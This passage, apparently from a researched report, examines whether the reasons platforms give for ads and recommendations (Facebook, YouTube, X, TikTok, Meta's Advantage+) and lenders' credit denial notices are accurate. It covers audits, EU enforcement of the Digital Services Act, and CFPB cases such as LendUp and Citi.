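Facebook's 84% covers only the half of its reasons whose source the researchers could establish. On YouTube, 98.9% of the reasons were broad. One notice could list "Google's estimation of your interests" and "Google's estimation of areas of your interest" as if they were different reasons.

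Precise wording is not evidence of accuracy. The researchers sorted the reasons with a program that searched for characteristic phrases, and it would have classed an invented age range as precise. It would have done the same with the 2018 Facebook notices that named Saarbrücken when the advertiser had set no location. YouTube's broad reasons, by contrast, might all be true. Even a true and precise reason can conceal the advertiser's choice. One Instagram notice gave the recipient's location as Germany, while Meta's repository showed that the advertiser had targeted the city of Bielefeld.

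The platforms also differ in whom they name as responsible for the targeting. Instagram shows users the advertiser's choices separately from what it inferred from their activity. On YouTube, 84% of the reasons do not indicate who set the criterion. On X, 88.6% refer to the advertiser and none mention X's own algorithms. All these platforms use software to decide which members of an audience receive an ad, so X's notices are very likely incomplete, however precise they are about age and place.

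### Facebook's notices from 2017 to 2025

Facebook's explanations changed over eight years. Until 2019, its notices listed plain criteria such as an age range, a place or an interest, often with values, and attributed them to the advertiser. About 60% referred to data the user had provided and 30% to activity on Facebook.

In 2019, Facebook revised the notices, which began to mention employers, education, video views and app use but often no longer made clear whether the information came from Facebook, the advertiser or tracking on other sites. From 2023, Facebook divided the notice into the advertiser's criteria and a summary of topics inferred from the user's activity, such as "You have interacted with ads about travel".

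The division makes it easier to see who was responsible for what. But Benzaamia and colleagues judge that the notices became less detailed, with fewer explicit values and no account of where the data came from. Their measure of precision does not capture this loss. It counts every demographic and interest-based reason in the eight years of data as precise, presumably because a topic such as travel is also a value. They also report that the redesign removed employer and education, although their appendix lists both as present until 2025.

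The extension captured the data fields behind each Facebook notice, and the researchers reconstructed the text from those fields. They could not identify any text for some fields. They also knew only what Facebook disclosed, not what the advertisers had selected, so they could not test whether the newer notices still leave out all but one of an advertiser's attributes, as the 2018 notices did.

### Search terms that only one profile saw

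YouTube's repetitive wording made the researchers doubt its accuracy, so they ran the test with four fresh profiles. They needed the same ad to reach all four. Interest-based ads would not work, because a missing interest might mean only that Google had not inferred it for that viewer. Ads targeted by search terms worked better, because the researchers could enter the same words from every profile.

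Four profiles searched for terms such as "Rent a car" and "Online Banking". The first was not logged in, the second had ad personalisation off, the third had personalisation on but search history off, and the fourth had both on. Across 60 searches, 11 ads reached all four profiles with the same advertiser, campaign and web address. Only the fourth profile got "search terms" as a reason.

The researchers could not confirm the obvious explanation, that Google used the searches for all four profiles and disclosed this to only one, because they had not bought the ads and did not know how the advertisers had targeted them. A large car-hire campaign might reach one viewer because of a search and another because of the time and place. Medjkoune and colleagues had the same problem in their earlier study. They considered treating any ad that reached all six of their profiles as a placed ad, but rejected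 the idea because a big campaign can reach every profile by outbidding its competitors.

The test did not include a fifth profile that made no searches. If the 11 ads had never reached such a profile, the case that Google was using the searches for everyone would be much stronger, but if the ads had reached it, the three shorter notices might have been complete. An omission is likely, but this test does not establish it as firmly as the placement test did.

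### Two choices the advertiser never made

Benzaamia and colleagues had firmer evidence about Google's repository, from the campaign they bought themselves. They selected only a location and left demographics, interests, keywords, devices and languages unrestricted, yet the repository also listed demographic information and contextual signals as their choices.

Two of the three attributions were therefore wrong, whatever Google's software had done. If the software used age or the content of a video to decide who saw the ad, the repository lists real factors but wrongly attributes them to the advertiser. Otherwise, it lists factors that played no part. Either error would mislead a regulator investigating discrimination, who might blame an advertiser for targeting by age when the advertiser had accepted all ages. This was a single campaign, but its settings were so ordinary that the error is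 unlikely to be rare.

### Notices against repositories

The team then compared notices with repository entries on a larger scale. This was laborious because none of the repositories offers a stable identifier for looking up an ad that a user has seen. The researchers linked 189 ads on YouTube, 1,458 on X, and 580 on Facebook and Instagram. They found no entry for 48% of the Facebook ads they looked up, even though the ads had run less than a year earlier.

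For each linked ad, the researchers checked whether every type of reason in the notice also appeared in the repository. They did not count types that appeared only in the repository, because a notice may legitimately show only the criteria that apply to its reader. The table gives the share of reasons with no counterpart in the repository and the number of reasons checked.

| Reason in the notice | Google | X | Meta |
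|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0% of 189 | 0% of 1,427 | 0% of 565 |
| Demographics | none to check | 0.4% of 1,064 | 0% of 580 |
| Interests or behaviour | 42% of 79 | 68% of 257 | 100% of 422 |
| Uploaded customer list | 0% of 1 | 93% of 440 | 100% of 5 |
| Similarity to another audience | 100% of 41 | 99% of 432 | 100% of 15 |
| Earlier contact with the advertiser | none to check | 68% of 84 | 100% of 11 |
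| Time of day | 100% of 131 | none to check | none to check |

Overall, 46.5% of the reasons in Google's notices and 28.9% of those in X's were missing from the companies' repositories. Many gaps occur because a repository has no field for the reason. Meta's has fields only for age, gender and location, so no other reason can appear there. Google's has no field for the time of day or for similarity to another audience, and these two account for 172 of its 205 missing reasons.

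The other 33 are harder to explain. Google told these viewers that an ad was based on their interests, but the interests field in its repository was empty. Perhaps Google's software chose the interest, and the repository lists only what advertisers choose. However, for the researchers' own campaign, the repository listed two criteria that they had not chosen, which is evidence against this explanation.

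X's repository is detailed but doesn't label its entries by type, so "computer games" could be an interest, a topic or a keyword. The researchers sorted the entries with rules of thumb, treating hashtags as keywords and account names as a sign of lookalike targeting. Some of the missing reasons may therefore be in the repository under a category the researchers did not recognise. Using these rules, they found contextual entries, which include keywords, for 991 ads, but only nine notices gave a contextual reason. X may be turning advertisers' keywords into interests when it writes the notices. That would explain how a notice could cite an interest in "luxury" when the repository listed luxury cruises, Louis Vuitton and Gucci, but this is a guess. For 15 of the linked ads, X told users only that the reason was not available.

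A mismatch between two disclosures proves that at least one is deficient only if both are meant to cover the same thing at the same level of detail. About 12% of the location entries on Meta's platforms differed from the notice because the repository gave a city and the notice gave the country. Both were true, and Benzaamia and colleagues did not consider the difference a problem.

A real mismatch can have several causes. Suppose X tells a user that they resemble the followers of some account, but its repository doesn't list that criterion. The advertiser may have chosen the criterion and X may have failed to record it. Or X's software may have added it afterwards, so that the repository is right about the advertiser's choices but lacks the delivery criteria that the recital asks for. The notice itself may also be wrong. In each case, X has disclosed less than Articles 26 and 39 together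 require, so a regulator would have grounds to investigate. To find the cause, an auditor would have to buy an ad on X or see the company's internal records.

### Enforcement by the European Commission

The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms under the Act, has begun to enforce Article 39. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million in its first non-compliance decision under the Act (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2026). The Commission found that X's ad repository was not transparent enough and that access to it was unreliable, which kept researchers from using it to examine potential threats. The fine also covered two other breaches. X sold a blue checkmark that deceived users about which accounts it had verified, and it failed to give researchers access to public data (European Commission, *Commission fines X €120 million under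 the Digital Services Act*, 2025). Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) called the amount lower than expected.

X had 90 working days to fix the faults in its repository, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. That period ran until spring 2026, and the Commission then had a month to issue its final decision.

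TikTok settled its case without a fine. In May 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's ad repository lacked required information about the content of ads, the users they targeted and who had paid for them. On the day it fined X, the Commission accepted TikTok's binding commitments to show ads in full, update the repository within 24 hours and include the targeting criteria that advertisers select.

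Both cases concerned the repositories, not the notices that users read, so they leave open whether a reason as broad as "time of day" gives a YouTube viewer the "meaningful information" that Article 26 requires. Benzaamia and colleagues doubt that it does, because such a phrase does not enable a viewer to understand or contest the use of their data.

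## TikTok's feed and Meta's automated targeting: explaining choices made by a learned system

When an advertiser asks Facebook to target people interested in photography, Facebook can repeat that criterion in a notice to the user, although its 2018 notices gave only one criterion each. No one specifies such a criterion for a video in a TikTok feed. A machine-learned model ranks the available videos for each viewer, using weights set by training rather than chosen by employees. TikTok can record the model's inputs and scores, but these don't state a reason in words. Separate software has to generate the reason, which may not match what moved the video up the ranking. A similar problem arises when people ask a language model to explain its own answer.

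*An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (Boeker and Urman, 2022) quotes the view that even the people who train recommendation systems cannot fully explain them. But a company can check a simple explanation without having a complete one. For example, to find out whether a user's comments had contributed to a recommendation, TikTok could in principle remove the comments from the model's input and rank the videos again. Outsiders can't do this, so they have looked for reasons they can check without access to the model.

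### "You commented on similar videos"

TikTok announced its explanations in December 2022. To see one, a viewer opens the share panel on a video and taps a question mark labelled "Why this video". TikTok's *Learn why a video is recommended For You* (2022) gives examples of the reasons shown. Some concern the viewer's activity, such as watching, liking, sharing, commenting, searching or following accounts, and others are that a video is recent or popular in the viewer's region. The company wrote that "technical models" powered its recommendations and that it had tried to make the details easier to understand. A reporter who tried the feature for dot.LA got short, repetitive phrases, mostly about having shared related content and enjoying long videos.

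Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, checked these explanations with automated test accounts. They collected many recommended videos, along with any explanations TikTok gave, and compared the stated reasons with the videos' metadata and each account's activity. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), who later reproduced parts of several TikTok studies in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, report that some of these accounts never engaged with a video, while others liked videos, shared them or followed accounts.

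TikTok's explanations included "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of all the videos it recommended to one account that had never posted a comment. If some of those videos had no explanation, the percentage among the explained videos was higher.

Suppose an account likes twenty cooking videos, and TikTok explains the next such video with "You liked similar videos". The likes are real, but the video might have appeared anyway because it was popular. An explanation that cites an action the account never took, such as a comment, is much easier to judge. A nonexistent comment cannot have influenced the ranking, so the explanation is wrong whatever the real reasons were.

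The word "similar" makes most such reasons hard to test, because the result depends on how the auditor measures similarity. Mosnar and colleagues compared the hashtags in feeds from several countries. By a strict measure, American feeds overlapped with each other by 25% to 38%, roughly ten times as much as with most of the foreign feeds. By a looser measure, which required only one full or partial match between two videos' hashtags, American feeds were 80% to 90% similar to each other and about 65% similar to most of the others. With a loose enough definition, TikTok could defend almost any claim about "similar videos". But the claim that a user commented on similar videos is false under any definition if the account has never commented.

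It is also easier to be sure of what an account didn't do than of what it did. When Mosnar and colleagues requested their own test accounts' data under the GDPR, the watch histories matched the accounts' behaviour almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. The same happened with ordinary accounts used only through the website. An auditor who had clicked "like" might therefore be wrong to assume that TikTok had registered it, a problem that doesn't arise when an account has never commented. Even if TikTok had logged comments by mistake, the explanation would have matched its records and still been false.

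The 34% rate comes from one account that never commented. Many real users comment occasionally, so the same explanation would often be true for them by chance. The test also cannot establish whether the other reasons in the notices influenced the platform's choices, since the accounts may have done the things those reasons describe.

Mousavi and colleagues also found that some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country", appeared in every explanation. A viewer who sees the same reason under every video can't learn from it why TikTok picked this one over thousands of other popular videos, though the reason may well be true and popularity may have influenced the choice.

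### Stock phrases and loose wording

The simplest guess is that TikTok attached stock phrases without checking what the viewer had done. The repetitive wording and the generic reasons on every notice fit this guess. But the phrase about comments appeared on only about a third of the videos, so something determined when TikTok used it, perhaps a property of the video or a random draw. An auditor could learn more by comparing accounts that comment with accounts that don't. If both got the phrase equally often, it would be unrelated to commenting. Stock phrases would explain the error but not excuse it, because viewers take "you commented" to be about them.

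TikTok's notice contains a false statement even on a more charitable reading. According to Social Media Today, TikTok introduces the list by saying that the reasons "may include" the ones shown. But "may" covers only whether the viewer's comments were a reason for the recommendation, and the panel still presents it as a fact that the viewer commented. In the lending example, a notice that hedged its reasons this way was misleading but contained no false sentence.

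TikTok might also use "commented" loosely, to mean any kind of engagement. Its announcement groups watching, liking, sharing, commenting and searching together as "user interactions", so several phrases could refer to one combined signal. Or the model may predict how likely a viewer is to comment on a video, and the software that writes the notice may present this prediction as a past event. If either guess is right, the notice misdescribed something that did affect the recommendation, and it would still mislead anyone who acted on it. For example, a viewer who wanted fewer videos of this kind might stop commenting, when the recommendation actually depended on how long they watched.

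### Which actions change the feed

*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments on TikTok's mobile app that watching videos can by itself reshape a feed. Most earlier audits had used the website.

To isolate the effect of one action, the researchers needed accounts with identical histories, so they developed a way to clone accounts. They recorded the data the app sent to TikTok about one account's viewing, altered it to look as if it came from a new account, and resent it. TikTok then treated the new account as if it had watched the videos. In a test with cooking videos, the feeds of four clones were statistically indistinguishable from the original's and contained far more cooking than the feeds of fresh accounts.

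In the main experiment, an account searched for a topic and watched 25 of the results. It then went through 200 recommended videos, watching those on the topic in full and skipping the others within two seconds. A comparison account did no search and skipped every video. When the topic was cooking, 89 of the first account's 200 recommended videos were about cooking, compared with 17 of the comparison account's.

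The accounts never commented, liked, shared or followed, so TikTok can personalise a feed heavily without these signals. Watching is therefore a plausible reason for many of the recommendations that TikTok had earlier attributed to comments. This is only an inference, because the two studies used different accounts at different times.

The researchers then cloned the accounts and changed their behaviour. In the first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for those that skipped them, and 4.75% for those that marked them "Not Interested", about the same as for accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. In 15 further runs on three topics, "Not Interested" reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did in ten, and the difference was not significant in the other five.

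After another 200 videos, some accounts began watching the topic again. The researchers counted a relapse if such an account was then shown significantly more videos on the topic than a twin account that continued to skip them or mark them "Not Interested".

| Topic | Videos on topic, of 200, after watching | Same, skipping everything | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
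| Cooking | 89 | 17 | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 76 | 3 | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 89 | 3 | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

Real people have several interests and are less consistent than these accounts, so Kaplan and colleagues do not claim that users would see changes of the same size. They studied the feed and not its explanations, but cloning could supply the ground truth that audits of explanations lack. An auditor could create two clones, have one comment on cooking videos, and check whether its feed and the platform's stated reasons changed together.

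Auditors who open every explanation on TikTok may change the feed they want to study. Kaplan and colleagues avoided pressing "Share" to look up each video because TikTok might take it as a sign of interest, and the "Why this video" button is in the same panel. Opening explanations could affect which videos the account gets, but it could not make a claim about nonexistent comments true.

### How long a finding about TikTok lasts

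In January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after Boeker and Urman's study, Mosnar and colleagues reran experiments on TikTok's feed. They paired each account that performed some action with a control account and had both go through 250 videos in each of four sessions, about a day apart.

Earlier studies had found that following a creator influenced the feed most and that watching more than 75% of a video had little extra effect. In 2025, watching had the most influence, and watching a video four times over had a strong effect. Liking had a delayed effect. When an account liked videos, the share of videos on its chosen interests fell at first, then rose sharply after about 1,000 videos and overtook the share for accounts that had only watched.

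TikTok probably changed its algorithm, but the studies also used different methods, which could explain some of the difference in their results. Some of the older experiments played the videos of interest for a smaller share of their length than the irrelevant ones, which could have hidden the effect of watching. And if TikTok ignored the likes and follows that were missing from the GDPR data, the 2025 study would have underestimated their effect. Mosnar and colleagues also warn that a different measure of similarity can produce completely different findings.

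Repeating such an audit is hard work. This one took about nine person-months. The code for one earlier study was no longer accessible, and TikTok banned five test accounts towards the end of the experiments and 15 more afterwards. *Algorithmic Audits on TikTok*, a summary from the researchers' institute, KInIT, shows how a small change can break an automated account. If TikTok changes the text on a cookie button from "Allow All" to "Accept", a program that looks for the old words can't click it.

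The 2025 study did not test the explanations again, so the 34% describes notices that TikTok produced before the 2024 publication. TikTok had already promised in 2022 to make its notices more detailed. The finding still shows that TikTok's explanations have not always been correct. A regulator who wanted to act on the current notices would need a new test, but a simple one would be enough because an account that never comments is easy to create.

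The reproduction also suggests that TikTok's list lacks a reason for what researchers call exploration, which is showing a video to find out whether the viewer likes something new. About 36% of the videos in the relevant experiments matched the interests the researchers had given the accounts, near the low end of the 30% to 50% that *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) had found. Some of the remaining videos are exploratory. The closest reasons to this that TikTok announced are that a video is recent or popular in the region. If the software has to add a personal reason to an exploratory video, it may have to pick a false one.

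Vombatkere and colleagues suggest that their own model of personalisation could generate more detailed explanations. The model estimates how closely a video relates to others in the feed, using a list of features that they acknowledge is not exhaustive. Such an explanation could accurately describe a video's resemblance to what the viewer watched before, but it would not establish that TikTok's model had used that resemblance.

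### Advertising without a chosen audience

Meta has also moved its ad targeting toward a learned system. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) describes how Meta removed thousands of targeting categories between 2022 and 2024, partly under pressure from civil rights settlements over discriminatory ads. Apple's privacy rules had also reduced Meta's direct access to data about users. Meanwhile, Meta introduced Advantage+ audience, a tool that lets advertisers run ads without specifying interests or demographics. Meta's software then chooses who sees each ad based on users' past purchases and other responses to ads, their browsing, and the ad interactions of people it classes as similar.

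The advertiser can still set some firm limits. Meta's *Advantage+ audience*, a guide for developers updated in June 2026, lists location, minimum age, language and excluded customer lists as limits the software will not exceed. According to an earlier version of the guide, the tool is on by default starting with version 23.0 of the programming interface, unless the advertiser has to choose a setting explicitly.

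Meta can also go beyond the criteria an advertiser selects. Meta's *Advantage Targeting* lists over 20 campaign goals, including clicks and app installs, for which the company turns on expansion beyond the chosen interests and beyond audiences that resemble existing customers. For example, if an advertiser selects photography, Meta may still show the ad to someone with no recorded interest in photography.

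When Meta expands an audience beyond the one the advertiser chose, a notice could report the advertiser's choice accurately and still be wrong about why a particular person saw the ad. Andreou and colleagues noticed a smaller version of this gap in 2018, when they treated the attributes advertisers selected as the reasons people saw their ads.

### Local ads, nationwide reasons

Castleman and Korolova recruited 201 Facebook users through the survey platform Prolific in early 2024 to see how Meta's notices dealt with automated targeting. Participants each submitted up to 22 ads, along with Meta's explanations, over three rounds about a week apart, for a total of 3,868 ads.

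The researchers identified local ads, such as those that named a town, gave a local phone number or advertised houses for sale. They sorted the explanations by the targeting information they contained. An explanation was generic if it gave only age, gender, language and a location as broad as the United States. It was interest-based if it named an interest, and activity-based if it cited something like a visit to the advertiser's website or inclusion on an uploaded customer list.

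The local ads had only a generic explanation in 67% of cases, an interest-based one in 17% and an activity-based one in 16%. A typical generic explanation gave as reasons an age of 18 or over and a primary location in the United States. Benzaamia and colleagues would class both reasons as precise, but together they describe most American adults.

Castleman and Korolova suspect that Advantage+ is behind these notices. If an estate agent in Ohio lets Meta's software choose the audience, the agent sets no local criteria for the notice to list. The notice could then list every choice the advertiser made and still omit whatever led the software to select this viewer. Meta generates the notice's separate section on the user's activity with models similar to those that deliver the ads. The researchers' categories cover only the advertiser's criteria, so the 67% does not measure how much that section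 might have added.

The evidence about the cause is circumstantial. Meta does not publish which advertisers use Advantage+, and the notices don't mention it. The researchers took generic explanations as a sign of automated targeting, but they acknowledge that they cannot reliably tell whether automated targeting was the reason.

According to Meta's guide, Advantage+ must respect location limits, so an estate agent's ad restricted to Columbus stays restricted when the tool is on. A notice that gives the whole country as the target therefore means either that the agent set no local limit or that Meta reported the limit too broadly. Meta has reported locations too broadly before, in the notices that gave only the country when its repository gave a city.

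The definition of a local ad also adds some doubt, because it depended on the ad's content and not on where the viewer lived. An ad for a Columbus restaurant counted as local even if it reached someone in Texas. For that viewer, "United States" might be a complete description of the targeting.

An auditor could separate these possibilities by buying the same local ad several times, with Advantage+ on or off and the location set to a city or the whole country, and comparing the notices. If the notices listed "United States" for an ad set to a city even with the tool off, the reporting would be at fault. If the notices always matched the setting, most of the 67% would come from advertisers who had chosen the whole country.

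### The "See less" button

Explanations are also meant to help people change what they see. If a Facebook notice names an interest, the user can choose "See less" for that interest. If it names a customer list, the user can find a setting to remove themselves from audiences built from such lists. But when the notice gives only a generic reason, such as that the user is an adult in the United States, no setting lets them tell Meta to stop using it.

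Castleman and Korolova tested Facebook's "See less" setting on two topics, parenting and body weight control. Facebook had promised that people who used it "won't get as many ads about that topic". The researchers randomly selected participants to use the setting, and 74 did. They also asked people who had received no ads on their topic to visit the websites of relevant advertisers, such as Pampers or WeightWatchers, which send data to Meta. They scored each ad as unrelated, somewhat related or related to the topic, and counted each somewhat related ad as half an ad.

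| Topic and group | Related ads, first round | Related ads, last round |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, used "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, did not | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Body weight, used "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Body weight, did not | 2.9% | 16.1% |

Ads about body weight increased both for those who used the setting and for those who did not, perhaps because of the website visits. The change did not differ significantly between the two groups for either topic (p = 0.23 for parenting and 0.13 for body weight, with a threshold of 0.10).

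The researchers call the setting ineffective, but their results don't support so strong a conclusion. On both topics the averages moved in the direction Facebook had promised, by 8.5 percentage points for parenting and 5.6 for body weight relative to the other group. Each person submitted only seven or eight ads per round, so a single ad could change their share by more than 12 points. A study this small could easily miss a moderate effect. The results are evidence against the setting removing nearly all ads on a topic, though Facebook never promised that much.

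In the last round, participants received 222 ads related to their topics, most with generic explanations. People who had pressed "See less" a week earlier but still got ads for diets or nappies usually could not learn from the explanation why the ads continued or which other setting might stop them.

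## Credit denial notices: false reasons found by regulators

A useless explanation on Facebook may leave a user still seeing diet ads, but a wrong reason for a refused loan may lead someone to spend a year fixing a problem that had nothing to do with the refusal. American lenders have had to give specific reasons since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, and regulators can check those reasons against lenders' files.

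### Why Congress wanted reasons

The duty applies when a lender refuses an application, closes an account, worsens its terms or turns down a request for a higher limit. The lender can send its reasons straight away or tell the applicant how to request them, according to the American Bar Association's *Adverse Action Notice Compliance Considerations for Creditors That Use AI*.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) sets out what Congress hoped denial notices would achieve. Applicants who know why they were denied can try to improve their credit, or correct a lender that relied on wrong information. Congress also expected the notices to help competition, and expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. Whether the notices reduce discrimination depends on someone being able to check the stated reasons, because a lender willing to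 discriminate will probably also be willing to give a false one.

Under the commentary on Regulation B, a lender must disclose its reason for denying credit even if the applicant can't see what that reason has to do with repaying a loan. For example, a lender that marked an applicant down for the age of their car must disclose "age of automobile".

Many applicants also get a second list, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. This list does not satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, since it explains the score rather than the refusal. Suppose a lender refuses someone because their income is too low for the loan, and also discloses that large card balances lowered their score. Both statements are true, but paying off the cards would not get the applicant the loan.

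### The checklist

Regulation B includes sample forms that lenders may use. They offer a checklist of the reasons lenders "most commonly consider" and a blank space for others. Simplified, the main part of a notice might look like this:

> We cannot approve your application. Our principal reasons are:
>
> - ☒ Income insufficient for amount of credit requested
> - ☐ Insufficient credit references
> - ☐ Length of residence
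> - ☐ Other: ____________

A lender using the checklist may be tempted to tick the closest reason even when none fits. A lender that automates its notices has to assign every variable in its model to a phrase. Writing new phrases takes work, and some would be awkward to send to a customer. Under the official notes on the forms, a lender does not meet its duty "by simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". If no box fits, it must change the form or fill in the blank.

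The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) gives examples of inadequate reasons. If a lender counts only references from banks and similar institutions, "insufficient credit references" is too broad, and the notice should specify bank references. An applicant given the broader reason might waste time getting a reference from a furniture shop. If an algorithm rejects someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would likely break the law, even if the lender regards the profession as a sign of future earnings. Such a notice gives the lender's inference instead of the fact it used. An applicant with a good salary would dispute the income figure and never learn that their occupation was the problem.

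If a lender cuts an existing customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would likely be too vague a reason, and the lender would probably have to name the type of shop, its location or the goods. The CFPB cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had limited people's credit partly because they spent money at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

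### Three cases of different weight

In three published cases, which differ in legal weight, the CFPB had access to lenders' records as well as their notices.

| Case | Who or what made the decisions | Legal status | Result on the notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| LendUp, 2021 | Not explained | Allegation, settled without a ruling | Over 71,800 allegedly inaccurate |
| Citi, 2023 | Staff | Agency findings in a settlement, neither admitted nor denied | Staff substituted false reasons; no total given |
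| Auto lenders, 2025 | Scoring models | Examiners' findings on unnamed lenders | Lenders had not tested their reasons; no false notice reported |

LendUp was an online lender in Oakland, California, that presented its loans as an alternative to payday loans. On 8 September 2021 the CFPB sued it, mainly over a loyalty scheme that promised repeat borrowers larger and cheaper loans. The CFPB also alleged that LendUp had sent over 71,800 denial notices that did not accurately describe the main reasons for the decision, and had missed the 30-day deadline for notifying over 7,400 applicants.

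The first number is hard to interpret. The CFPB did not explain how the errors arose in either its announcement or its case summary, *LendUp Loans, LLC*. It also did not disclose how many notices LendUp sent in total, so nobody can calculate an error rate. And it did not specify whether the notices named factors that had played no part, left out factors that had, or were too vague. So many errors suggest that software was attaching the wrong phrases, but this is a guess. TikTok's software may have made the same mistake when it gave a reason about comments to an account that had never posted any.

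The two sides settled in December 2021, so no court tested the allegation. LendUp neither admitted nor denied it in the *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021). The order permanently banned the company from lending and imposed a $100,000 penalty. It also set redress at $40.5 million but suspended payment because LendUp could not afford it. The redress was for finance charges on loans made under the loyalty scheme, so even full payment would not have compensated anyone for receiving a false reason. LendUp expected to dissolve within about three months, so more details about the notices are unlikely to emerge.

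### "Gimme some reasons I can use"

The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023) concerns applications for store-branded and co-branded credit cards that Citi staff reviewed by hand between 2015 and 2021. The CFPB found that staff gave extra scrutiny to applicants whose surnames ended in -ian or -yan, and often refused them, especially if they lived in or near Glendale, California. Staff took the surnames as a sign of Armenian origin and suspected these applicants of planning to run up large bills and leave the country.

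Refusing credit because of national origin is illegal, so staff needed other reasons to put in the notices. In 2016 an employee about to refuse such an application asked a colleague, "gimme some reasons I can use". The colleague sent several, and one second later the employee replied that the application was "declined due to possible credit abuse". In 2018 another employee asked a manager how to document these refusals, since staff could not tell customers they were refused for living in Glendale. Supervisors and trainers had told staff not to discuss the practice in writing or on recorded phone lines. Employees who failed to spot and refuse these applications risked their performance ratings and pay.

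The CFPB also had a statistical analysis showing that Citi refused applicants with these surnames significantly more often than others in a similar position. This is good evidence that the names influenced decisions overall, but it can't identify which people Citi refused because of their names, or what their notices contained. The messages provide some of this missing evidence, because they show staff looking for a reason to give in place of the real one. But they cover only a few decisions, and the order gives no count of false notices.

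Some employees may have believed that "possible credit abuse" was the reason, because they associated Armenian names with fraud. The notice would still have been wrong, as in the CFPB's example about professions, because it stated what the employee inferred from the name but not the name itself. The CFPB went further and called the stated reasons pretexts.

If a programmer assigns the wrong phrase to a variable, the software can produce thousands of false notices without anyone intending it or noticing. Employees would not have messaged each other about the error, so an investigator would have to look for it by rerunning the decisions with the stated factors changed. That test would have found nothing wrong with Citi's software if the software correctly printed whatever reason an employee had entered.

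Citi accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. According to the CFPB's case summary, *Citibank, N.A.*, Citi paid a $24.5 million penalty and was ordered to provide $1.4 million in redress. It also had to monitor staff communications and analyse its decisions for discrimination at least once a year. In October 2025, less than two years later, the CFPB ended these obligations and waived any alleged non-compliance. The CFPB's *Order Terminating the Consent Order* (2025) restates the violations the agency had identified and does not retract them.

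### Auto lenders that had not tested their reasons

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes examinations of car-loan lenders, some of whose scoring models used more than a thousand variables. Each lender had a procedure for reducing a model's score to the few principal reasons listed on a notice. The examiners found that the lenders had never validated whether these procedures produced accurate results.

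This finding is about testing. The report does not identify any false notices, and all of them may have been accurate. It also does not show how common the failing was, because the CFPB generally writes "institutions" in the plural to protect the lenders' anonymity, even when a finding may concern only one.

The examiners could probably have tested the reasons in denial notices against the lenders' models. In separate examinations of credit card lenders, CFPB teams built alternative versions of the lenders' models to see whether they could reduce racial disparities without losing much accuracy. A team that can do this could also take a sample of refused applicants, change the factors named in their notices, and check whether the model would then have approved them. A reason could fail this test and still be correct, because the law does not require that changing a principal reason would have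 led to approval. But a factor that never moved the score under any combination of changes would clearly be a wrong reason. The CFPB did not report any such test. It told the lenders to test their own methods, and they responded with new procedures and validation reports, which the examiners were still reviewing when the CFPB published its findings.

### Why outsiders rarely check

Applicants receive the notice, but they don't have access to the model and usually can't see the lender's file. Researchers normally start with none of these.

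The methods that worked on platforms work poorly in lending. Auditors could give TikTok accounts an invented history, but inventing a loan applicant means making false statements to a lender, which can be a crime. Volunteers could apply truthfully, but they can't reapply with only one fact changed. Repeated applications can also distort the results, because each one can add an inquiry to the applicant's credit report, and more inquiries can lower a credit score.

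Complaints offer some leads. The CFPB used to publish consumers' own accounts of their disputes with financial companies, but in August 2026 it announced that it would stop, citing a concern that they were one-sided (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). The concern is fair if the aim is to establish why a lender made a decision. Suppose a notice cites missed payments and the applicant has never missed one. The lender may have invented the reason, or it may have relied on a credit report that included someone else's debts. In the second case, the notice is false about the applicant but correct about the decision, and it has served the purpose Congress intended by exposing the mistake. A reader can't tell from the complaint alone which of these happened, but a researcher or journalist who saw many similar complaints about one lender would know where to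 look.

Mortgages are a partial exception. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, many lenders report their applications to the government, including reasons for refusals, and the public version of the data includes details such as income and the ratio of debt to income. Researchers can therefore check whether applicants refused for having too much debt had more debt relative to their income than those the same lender approved. The stated reason would look doubtful if they did not. A higher ratio would make the reason plausible but wouldn't prove it, because the public data omit credit scores and other facts the lender saw. The reason a lender reports to the government may also differ from the one it sent to the applicant.

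### What remains after the circulars

In its 2022 circular, the CFPB said that a lender must give specific reasons even if its model is too complex for the lender to identify them, and that failing to understand its own model is no defence. If a model prevents a lender from giving accurate reasons, the lender may not use it for credit decisions. A footnote covered post-hoc explanation methods, which estimate a model's reasons after it has produced a result. Because these methods only approximate the model, the lender must be able to validate them, and the CFPB warned that this may be impossible for models that are hard to interpret.

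The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, as its list of *Withdrawn Guidance* shows. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center (2025). The law firm Krieg DeVault reports that the CFPB was cutting back enforcement to avoid duplicating other regulators' work, and that it argued nobody had a right to rely on non-binding guidance. The CFPB said it would reissue such guidance only where that reduced the burden of compliance.

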